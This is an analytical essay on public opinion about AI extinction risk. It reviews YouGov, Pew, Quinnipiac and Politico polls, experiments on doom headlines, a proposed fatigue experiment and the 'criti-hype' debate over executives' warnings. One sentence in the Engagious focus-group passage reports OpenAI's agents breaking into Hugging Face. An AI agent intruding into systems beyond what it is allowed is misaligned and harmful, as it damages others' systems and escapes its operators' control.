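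General pessimism about AI levelled off in YouGov's polls after mid-2025. The share expecting AI to have negative effects on society was 47% in June 2025, 45% that August (YouGov, 2025), and 46% in April 2026.

### Groups that moved in opposite directions

The overall level of concern in Pew's series stayed flat, but the parties moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, among whom the share rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties changed little.

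Concern about extinction rose similarly among liberals, by 19 points in YouGov's polls. Conservatives became less uneasy about AI in daily life in the other series, but in YouGov's they became no less concerned that it might end the human race.

Politics probably explains more of this than the content of the news stories does. Republicans' concern fell mostly between 2023 and 2025, while Democrats' rose only after 2024, as Donald Trump returned to office and backed fast AI development. Democrats also grew more worried about other effects of AI. The share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75% in two years, while Republicans' answers hardly changed. An Associated Press poll reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* found that about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment,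 up from about half the year before.

The partisan split is narrower on some questions about human extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about it, a difference well within the margin of error for groups of that size. In a Politico poll that September, 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider split in a poll that month on the risks of AI in general, which 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans called very serious. Perhaps the phrase "AI risks" had become more partisan than talk of human extinction.

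Concern also shifted within age groups, though this has received less attention. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Three years later, the figures were 43% and 44%. The fall among younger adults and the rise among older ones roughly cancelled out.

These groups are small. In 2026, 282 people under 30 and 209 people over 64 answered, so a change within either group must be about 12 points to clearly exceed chance. Both changes are that large, though the older group's only narrowly. The 2023 figures also come from the redesigned survey with its nine causes of extinction, and the redesign may have affected young people's answers differently from other people's.

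Young people became more wary of AI in general. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 30% in 2023, and the rise over the latest year was larger than in any other age group. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes the same trend and links it to fear of losing jobs. Some young adults might have become less worried since 2023 that AI would kill them, even as they grew more worried that it would keep them from finding work.

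### How wording moves the answer

In autumn 2026, 33% of Americans in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll saw a high risk of extinction, while 73% in a Quinnipiac poll were concerned about human survival. A third poll shows how much of that gap comes from the way pollsters add up answers.

From 13 to 15 September, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Russian news agency Interfax reports that another 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw none and 15% couldn't say. An editor could take at least four different figures for public concern from these results, depending on which answers she counted as concern.

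| Poll | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | A high risk of extinction | 33% |
| Politico | A significant risk or near certainty | 37% |
| Quinnipiac | Very concerned | 38% |
| Politico | A moderate risk or more | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Politico | Any risk at all, including a very small one | 78% |

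The stricter answers in the three polls are only 5 points apart, at 33%, 37% and 38%. About a third of Americans seem to have thought the danger was serious, and roughly another third thought it was real but moderate.

Politico reported that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day," counting those who saw at least a moderate risk. Read literally, that phrase also covers people who saw a very small risk, which would raise the share to 78%. Common Dreams changed "say" to "fear" in its headline, although the poll was about how large people thought the risk was. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents "warn of moderate risk", but only 26% chose that answer, and the other 37% rated the risk higher.

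The Quinnipiac University Poll's question was easier to agree with than YouGov's. Quinnipiac asked about future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival", while YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race. Something can potentially threaten survival without ever ending it. The threat in Quinnipiac's question could also come from people using AI, which YouGov's wording suggests less strongly. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

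The two polls also gave uncertain people different options. Only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer on human survival, while 18% of YouGov's in April 2026 chose "not sure". Leaving those people out raises YouGov's 45% to about 54%, which closes about a third of the gap between the polls. The rest could be due to the wording or to the September warnings, since the polls were taken five months apart.

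An April 2023 YouGov poll shows how readily people can say they are "concerned" about a possible cause of human extinction. The poll listed nine causes. Among Americans, 25% were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and 10% were that concerned about all nine causes. More people were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity (66%) than about humanity ending at all (43%), which is inconsistent because the second includes the first. YouGov thought that naming a particular cause makes people more likely to say they are worried about it. This effect presumably explains some of the 46% who were concerned about AI ending humanity.

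Other September polls asked about less extreme outcomes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, harm that could include crashing a power grid. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up 3 points from August and the highest share since the pollsters first asked in March. But the poll had 1,277 respondents, so a 3-point change between polls is within the margin of error.

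The question Quinnipiac has repeated more often may be the best check on how the September wave affected opinion about AI in general. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had changed little since March, even though 69% had by then followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the September warnings, indicates by its title that worry is also rising in Britain. It is about the impact of AI in general, so it is closer to Pew's series than to the extinction question. Still, a rise in Britain makes it less likely that growing worry is only a product of American party politics.

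### Where extinction ranks

Concern about extinction from AI looks much smaller when people have to choose between worries. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two.

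Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and gave AI priority. Another 4% gave AI priority without thinking extinction likely, so they must have had other concerns, perhaps jobs or data centres. Politicians who hear from constituents worried about AI should not assume that extinction is the reason.

A voter can be very worried about AI and still rank two other issues above it, so Jain goes too far in taking the result to mean that almost nobody is very concerned. Voters may also see no point in ranking a danger that they think neither party will do anything about. The poll is good evidence that extinction from AI was a low political priority before September 2026, but weaker evidence of how worried people were.

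AI also ranks low among possible causes of extinction. In April 2023 it came fifth of nine in YouGov's list, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. When YouGov later asked people in several Western countries to choose up to three likely causes, only 9% to 16% in each country chose robots or AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. In the American part of that survey, which YouGov (2025) ran in August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Two months earlier, 43% of Americans had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but most of them evidently considered other causes more likely.

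People are also less concerned about extinction than about more ordinary harms from AI. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 54% about privacy and 45% about the replacement of jobs. The lowest figure among the fifteen harms listed was 37%, for social biases, twice the 18% who were very concerned about extinction. Losing work was the top fear in a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans conducted for Anthropic in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. Quinnipiac University (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% in less than a year.

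### What the dip and recovery mean for the fatigue claim

The share of Americans who said they were concerned fell between 2023 and the winter of 2024–25, as we would expect if audiences were growing tired of the coverage. By December 2024, Americans had been reading for about twenty months that AI might kill them.

Less news coverage of extinction could also explain this result, though no count of articles confirms or rules out such a drop. Other news may have mattered as well, since YouGov's December interviews began three weeks after a presidential election.

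Familiarity is another possible explanation. Millions of people began using chatbots during those months, and a program that writes poems and makes arithmetic mistakes may not seem like a threat to humanity. The polls only weakly support this. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In December 2024, concern was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 13 points above the average. This doesn't prove that familiarity increases fear, because people who worry about AI may be more inclined to learn about it. But the share of Americans using AI at least daily rose from 11% in August 2025 to 18% in April 2026, and concern about extinction did not fall.

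The same figures fit poorly with the fatigue explanation. People who know a lot about AI have probably read more warnings than most, so they should be among the first to tire of them. Their concern could still have fallen between 2023 and 2024, but there is no earlier figure for this group to check that against.

Concern had recovered to 43% by June 2025, which is evidence against permanent fatigue. If repetition had worn out people's capacity to worry about extinction, concern should have stayed low or kept falling as the warnings continued. The recovery came more than a year before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his warning can't have caused it. Fatigue could still have been temporary, since people may tire of a subject, ignore it for a while and worry again when something new happens.

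The political split is also hard to reconcile with the idea that repetition affects everyone the same way. Liberals and conservatives have lived through the same three years of warnings, and right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones in their articles on harms. Yet liberals became much more concerned about extinction, while conservatives' concern did not change. The fatigue claim could still be true if conservatives were tiring of the warnings while something else offset the drop in their concern, or if liberals were immune to fatigue. Both are possible, but neither follows from the idea that people stop worrying about what they hear too often.

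YouGov draws a new sample for each poll, so the series can't show whether individuals changed their minds. If 15% of Americans had stopped worrying about extinction between 2023 and 2026 because they were sick of hearing about it, and another 14% had started worrying because of what AI could now do, the total would have gone from 46% to 45%, as it did. YouGov also didn't ask how many stories about extinction people had read, so we can't distinguish people who were tired of the warnings from those who never saw them.

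The poll came closest to measuring tiredness in April 2026, when respondents could choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI. 14% chose "overwhelmed" and 11% "indifferent", while 54% chose "cautious" and 23% "scared". The question was about the technology, so the answers are only weak evidence of tiredness with the news.

If fatigue with doom stories has reduced concern in any age group, it is most likely adults under 30. They began as the most worried group, and their concern about extinction fell sharply even as their opinion of AI got worse. But fear of unemployment, rather than fatigue, could have replaced their fear of extinction, and in April 2026 more than a fifth of them told YouGov they weren't sure whether they were concerned.

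## What experiments show about reading doom headlines

Polls can't show whether stories about extinction changed anyone's mind, because people who read them may already have been more worried. In an experiment, researchers decide at random who reads what. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike, so a clear difference afterwards must come from the reading.

Few experiments have tested how people react to headlines about extinction from AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Only about 31 of them (12.4%) used survey experiments, and hardly any of the empirical work covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks.

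### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments on doom headlines so far, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, and were not studying fatigue.

Some experts were making this complaint before ChatGPT came out. In 2022 interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, participants worried that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from more pressing issues. The complaint became much more common after the warnings of 2023. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of Nature urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software,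 said that putting hypothetical dangers first would divert money and lawmakers' attention. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

Critics often add that the distraction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a future superintelligence than the flaws in their current products. But Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, similarly complained about the distraction in November 2023, so at least one large company saw little advantage in the subject.

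### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice.

The researchers randomly divided the participants in each study into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about catastrophic risks from AI, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

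Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. The first study asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, which the researchers called capability. They later decided this question mixed two things, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study asked all three questions.

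The table shows how far the ratings of people who read about catastrophe differed from those of the control group.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
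| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one point while the rest stayed where they were. The P value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, three or four P values would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers adjusted the values upwards.

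In the experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. The effect was modest, at 6% or 7% of the range in both studies that used a five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, it was only about 3% of the range and, after adjustment, could have been due to chance.

They also found that these headlines did not consistently make present harms seem less serious. Six of the seven differences for present harms were positive, though most were too small to distinguish from zero.

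The exception is the second study's result on impact, which only just missed significance and deserves more weight than the article's title suggests. The third study was larger and did not reproduce it. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that the true effect there was probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 would be surprising. But half of the second study's participants were British and all of the third's were American, so the headlines could have affected British readers differently.

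Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they were picturing human extinction. The scale may partly explain this, because someone who rates mass unemployment 9 out of 10 can rate extinction only one point higher.

The experiments' three questions were all about what people believed AI could do, would do or would change, not how worried they were. The experiments are therefore better evidence that headlines change people's beliefs than that headlines frighten them, though Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are "much more worried about present risks".

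Because the control group read nothing, some of the effect might come from reading any news about AI. A survey of AI experts described in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had a better control group. Its members received a WIRED article about AI that did not mention existential risk, while other participants received a warning about AI.

Ratings are also a fairly weak test of distraction, because people can rate two dangers highly without having to put one first. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank the risks and asked whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the article concentrates on the three ratings.

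### Whether governments and funders were distracted

The claim can also be about institutions, which have limited budgets and time even if their citizens can worry about several things at once. The evidence on this version comes from events, mostly in 2023, and is weaker than evidence from an experiment.

In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than double its previous grant of $570,000 over five. In October, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. On 1 November, ten American foundations announced plans to spend more than $200 million addressing AI's present harms. Google searches for AI ethics also rose after the warnings that spring.

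The Bletchley summit fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British government said it wasn't playing down those other problems but that existing national and international processes were better places to deal with them.

None of this shows what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. AI was attracting far more money and attention than before, so campaigners against bias could have received larger grants but still less than they would have otherwise. Foundations also take months to approve grants, so the 2023 figures might be too early to show an effect. But the worst version of the claim, that work on present harms would get very little money and lawmakers would ignore it, did not come true that year.

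Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who often criticizes AI hype, said after the experiments appeared that he had been wrong to think warnings about extinction distract from present harms. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because he had seen campaigners on the two issues benefit from each other's work. Other critics still make the argument, including Lennard in September 2026. She could be right that extinction coverage kept military AI off the front pages in a particular week. But over the longer period, only about 3% of AI articles mentioned extinction, too few to have crowded out much other coverage.

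### Longer warnings

Five headlines take a minute or two to read, but some researchers have tested longer material. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave 100 people a packet they called "Doomsday", with excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. They analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test.

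After reading the packet, these readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The researchers calculated that the change was 147,324 times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none. This figure measures how strong the evidence is that opinions changed, not how much they changed. The readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, but that result is less secure because the researchers asked different questions before and after, in the same order for everyone, and the second set may have invited more doubt. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising because the readers had just read several pages about catastrophe.

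An audience at Harvard heard even more about AI risk from Nate Soares in March 2026. He talked about his book for 13 minutes, answered a moderator's questions and objections for about 35, then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which he wrote with the moderator, compares 89 people's answers before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The study had no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted.

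The study's more useful finding is that people who were already more familiar with the subject raised their estimates less often. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

This may be fatigue, or it may be that people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again. The groups started the evening with similar estimates, so those who had heard the most warnings were no less convinced of the danger. But people who are sick of a subject rarely give up an evening to hear about it, so the audience probably included few of them.

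A much shorter text also seemed to raise concern in a pilot study by Wilson. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned. But they were judging their own change in concern, and they could easily have guessed which answer would please Wilson.

### What makes a warning persuasive

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a survey in which researchers showed Americans several arguments that AI is dangerous. The argument that experts are worried, which news stories about extinction rely on most, did worst. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best. Adding counterarguments reversed the overall effect. AI Impacts called the survey casual, so the exact order of the arguments shouldn't carry much weight. But the effect of counterarguments matters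 for news coverage, because a story that quotes a sceptic could leave readers less worried than they were before.

The research firm Engagious tested longer scripts in focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. In July 2026, the firm used a script to argue that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies did. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In August, the firm replaced the executives' worries with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack. Many were horrified and no longer found catastrophe far-fetched.

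If repeated warnings had left these people unable to respond, a new example should not have made so much difference. But the firm gives no sample sizes, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. The August script, for example, admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. The July participants had also supported specific safety rules whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

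### Extinction against jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction with other subjects in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 of these questions.

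Of the topics, jobs scored highest and children also scored well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This test produces a ranking, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people. "Mobilising" means only that respondents predicted a message would get them to act, and nobody had to sign or send anything. The researchers' focus groups give a reason to doubt such predictions. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected jobs with politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

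Three messages are also too few to represent a whole theme. One message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, and without it people chose that theme as best and worst about equally often. One poorly chosen sentence could also have lowered the score for extinction. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, even though both involved mass death. Perhaps people respond better to messages about a catastrophe when they can picture how it would happen.

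All four authors work for organizations that try to influence opinion or policy on AI. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of the risks, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail. But they were looking for the best campaign message, not trying to find out what people believe or how worried they are.

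Their explanations for the result are less well tested than the result. They cite terror management theory, the idea that people defend themselves against reminders of death, and research showing that people underestimate exponential growth. They also argue that people struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Experiments on other subjects support these ideas, but the message test did not measure participants' fear of death or their estimates of growth. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

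Some evidence goes against the idea that reminders of death make people dismiss a warning. After reading about an AI catastrophe, Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated AI as more capable of causing one, not less. Trippenbach and colleagues also mention *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They say it succeeded because many viewers remembered the Second World War. That is plausible, but it means that a reminder of death isn't enough by itself to make a message fail.

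### Why one reading cannot show fatigue

In all of these experiments, people encountered the warnings in a single session. Reading five headlines in a row involves some repetition but leaves little time to get bored, and the participants were paid to read. A newspaper reader tired of the subject would skip the stories, so these results can't show whether people still choose to open them.

The participants had lived through the coverage of 2023, and reading five more headlines in 2024 still changed their ratings. That counts against the strongest version of the fatigue claim, that people stop responding altogether. They might have responded much more strongly in early 2023, but nobody ran the same experiment then.

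Immediate answers also can't show how long an effect lasts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments on other topics in which a conversation with an AI shifted people's views by 12.9 percentage points. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, only 1.9 points remained. The effect of talking to a human persuader fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. If the 0.28-point effect of doom headlines faded in the same proportion as the AI's, about 0.04 points would remain.

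Fading worry is different from fatigue, in which a reader reacts less to each new story. A reader whose worry has faded may be just as alarmed by the next one. The two readers could give the same answers in a poll taken between stories.

### An experiment that could show it

To test fatigue, researchers would have to randomize how many warnings people see over several weeks. They could send every participant three news stories a week for six weeks. Half the participants would get 12 stories about extinction from AI among their 18, and the other half would get no stories about it. Because both groups would get the same number of stories, neither should be more tired of the study itself.

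In the seventh week, half of each group would read a new story about extinction and the other half a neutral story about AI. The researchers could then calculate how repetition had changed people's response:

Effect of repetition = (worry after extinction story − worry after neutral story, among people who had many warnings) − (the same difference among people who had none)

A negative result would mean that the new story had less effect on people who had already received many like it. Adding a group with only three earlier warnings would help show whether the decline was gradual.

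The researchers would need to measure attention, belief and worry separately. They could record which stories people chose to open during the six weeks, ask them for the probability of extinction by a certain date, and ask how anxious they felt about it. If people opened fewer stories but gave the same probability, they would be avoiding the news without having changed their minds. If belief held steady while worry fell, habituation would be the better explanation. The researchers should also ask about boredom and annoyance, since issue fatigue involves both.

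Some participants would quit, and the most tired would probably quit first, so an analysis of only those who finished could miss the fatigue. The researchers would have to report how many people left each group and treat a higher number in the group that got the warnings as a possible sign of fatigue.

The sample would also have to be large. Suppose a story raises worry by 0.28 points on a five-point scale among fresh readers but only half as much among tired ones. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.1, an 80% chance of detecting that 0.14-point gap requires:

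People per group = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.1² ÷ 0.14² ≈ 1,940

To finish with about 7,700 people across all four groups, the study would have to start with about 11,000 if 30% dropped out. That is slightly more than in all three of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments combined, and the researchers would have to pay participants for seven weeks instead of one short session.

Even then, the researchers couldn't control what people read elsewhere. In September 2026, participants who were supposed to see no warnings would have heard about Jacob Coxon anyway, making the groups more alike and any fatigue harder to detect. Six weeks is also much shorter than three years. But the researchers could wait two months before showing some participants the final story. If they responded as strongly as fresh readers, fatigue would be temporary, which could help explain why concern fell in YouGov's polls and then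 recovered.

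## Whether people trust executives who give warnings

In May 2023, a reader could already have dismissed the first warning she saw because she thought a chief executive who called his own product dangerous was trying to sell it. Unlike fatigue, this distrust doesn't require repeated warnings, because it depends on who is speaking and what she thinks he gains. An experiment that varied only the number of warnings would therefore not detect it.

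Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much the suspected motive matters:

Odds of danger after a warning = odds before × (chance he would warn if the danger is real ÷ chance he would warn if it is not)

Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and thinks an executive would warn about a real danger 80% of the time. If she thinks he would warn 60% of the time even without a danger, because warnings attract investors, his warning raises her estimate only to about 7%. If she thinks he would warn just 10% of the time without a danger, because warnings scare off customers, it rises to about 30%.

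Her estimate doesn't fall in either case. A warning from someone she distrusts gives her little reason to worry more, but it is not normally a reason to worry less.

### The argument that doom is advertising

The suspicion has a name, "criti-hype". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* credits the term to Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech whom Vice interviewed about AI doom. Vinsel originally had in mind outside critics who take a company's boasts at face value and present them as dangers. Someone who warns that Facebook can control minds, for example, is repeating what Facebook would like advertisers to believe. Writers now also apply the term to companies' own warnings. Jones's *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech."

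Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argued in Fortune that warnings about AI's risks help sell it, whether or not anyone intends them to. He was writing a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both looking towards trillion-dollar stock market listings. Investors paying that much want to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history. A technology that could wipe out civilization, he wrote, "can surely handle some work emails." He accepts that the risks can be real and doesn't accuse Coxon or Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of lying.

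That makes his argument hard to refute but also limits what it proves. If honest and cynical warnings both count as advertising, calling a warning advertising doesn't show whether it is true.

Serazio also studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials he describes offer help with book clubs and eulogies. This suggests that fear of extinction doesn't help sell chatbots, since some company would presumably have used it in a commercial if it did. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) says that talk of danger helps with fundraising, because it suggests that only a few companies can build AI safely, but is "a scary pitch to consumers."

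*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) goes further than Serazio. This reading list, published nine days after Coxon resigned, was for people whose friends and relatives were asking whether to be afraid. It quotes *The AI Con*, a book by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. The book calls "doomers" and "boosters" two sides of the same coin, because both believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful. It also calls the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or even nonexistent. In their view, a politician who fears extinction has accepted the industry's story about itself. Bender told the BBC that the warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and distract from present harms, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering,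 Faculty Associate says* (2026).

Serazio's argument is about how warnings serve a company, while Bender and her colleagues also make a claim about AI's capabilities. Their claim could be right, but only technical evidence can establish it, not the fact that executives profit from fear.

The timing of the warnings also only partly fits the marketing argument. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch", but thought talk of extinction had gone out of fashion as executives turned to predicting job losses. Five months later, a researcher leaving his job put extinction back in the headlines.

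### Replies to the marketing argument

Many people who give these warnings have no AI product to sell. Some are academics, and others have quit jobs at AI companies. Lichtenberg notes that people more senior and better credentialed than Coxon had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Bender and colleagues put the word "whistleblower" in quotation marks and describe a subculture that fervently believes it is building a machine god. But people who fervently believe something are not running a marketing campaign. The complaint is then that they are sincere but wrong, which is a reason to examine their arguments.

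A second reply is that fear is bad for business. *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*, a May 2026 column by Rob Walker in Fast Company Middle East, asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone by dwelling on how it might destroy attention spans. Walker cites a March 2026 NBC poll in which 57% said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. He grants that the warnings are partly hype and partly a display of responsibility, but thinks companies have let fear define their brands. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model as "fear-based marketing", though OpenAI soon restricted a security tool of its own.

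Some people inside the industry seem to agree with Walker. Angelo (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric, which included forecasts of mass job losses. Companies need public goodwill to build data centres as well as to sell their products. According to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), a record number of data centres were cancelled in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. However, people may oppose a nearby data centre because of its noise or electricity use without having thought about extinction. Walker also notes that more people are using AI even as opinions of it sour, so it isn't clear that fear has driven away many customers.

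The third reply is that a company trying to avoid regulation would be foolish to tell governments that its product might kill everyone. Walker offers little support for this, saying only that many executives have *claimed* to want oversight. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues the opposite in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, comparing AI with tobacco. When American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, they decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the public with warnings about future risks. Jones suspects regulatory capture, in which large companies support rules that hurt their smaller rivals more than themselves.

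The best evidence on this would be which rules a company supports. Support for a licence that only large firms could afford would fit Jones's suspicion. Support for a rule that slowed all the leading companies would fit it less well, although even that rule could protect whoever was ahead.

### Speaking against one's own interest

Psychologists have long tested how a speaker's apparent motives affect persuasion. In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview about the powers of the courts. A criminal who argued for weaker courts persuaded almost nobody, but when he argued for stronger ones, he was about as persuasive as a respected public official. The students disliked him either way, but he had no selfish reason to want stronger courts.

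Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken developed the idea in 1978. They distinguished between discounting a speaker because his background may have kept him from knowing the truth and discounting him because he may know it but be unwilling to say it. When a politician expected to side with business sided with the environment instead, people thought he was less biased and he changed more minds.

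These results could make an AI executive the most convincing person to warn about AI, or one of the least, depending on where readers think his interest lies. Those who think he needs to reassure customers will take the warning as a confession, while those who think he wants to impress investors will take it as a boast. Fortune (2026) argues that engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors saw Amodei's warnings and safety policy as diligence, but that these people were always likely to trust his motives. It compares AI companies with airlines, which learned that naming a fear about themselves was worse than saying nothing. The motives of someone who resigns over the danger are easier to judge, because he visibly gives up his job to give the warning.

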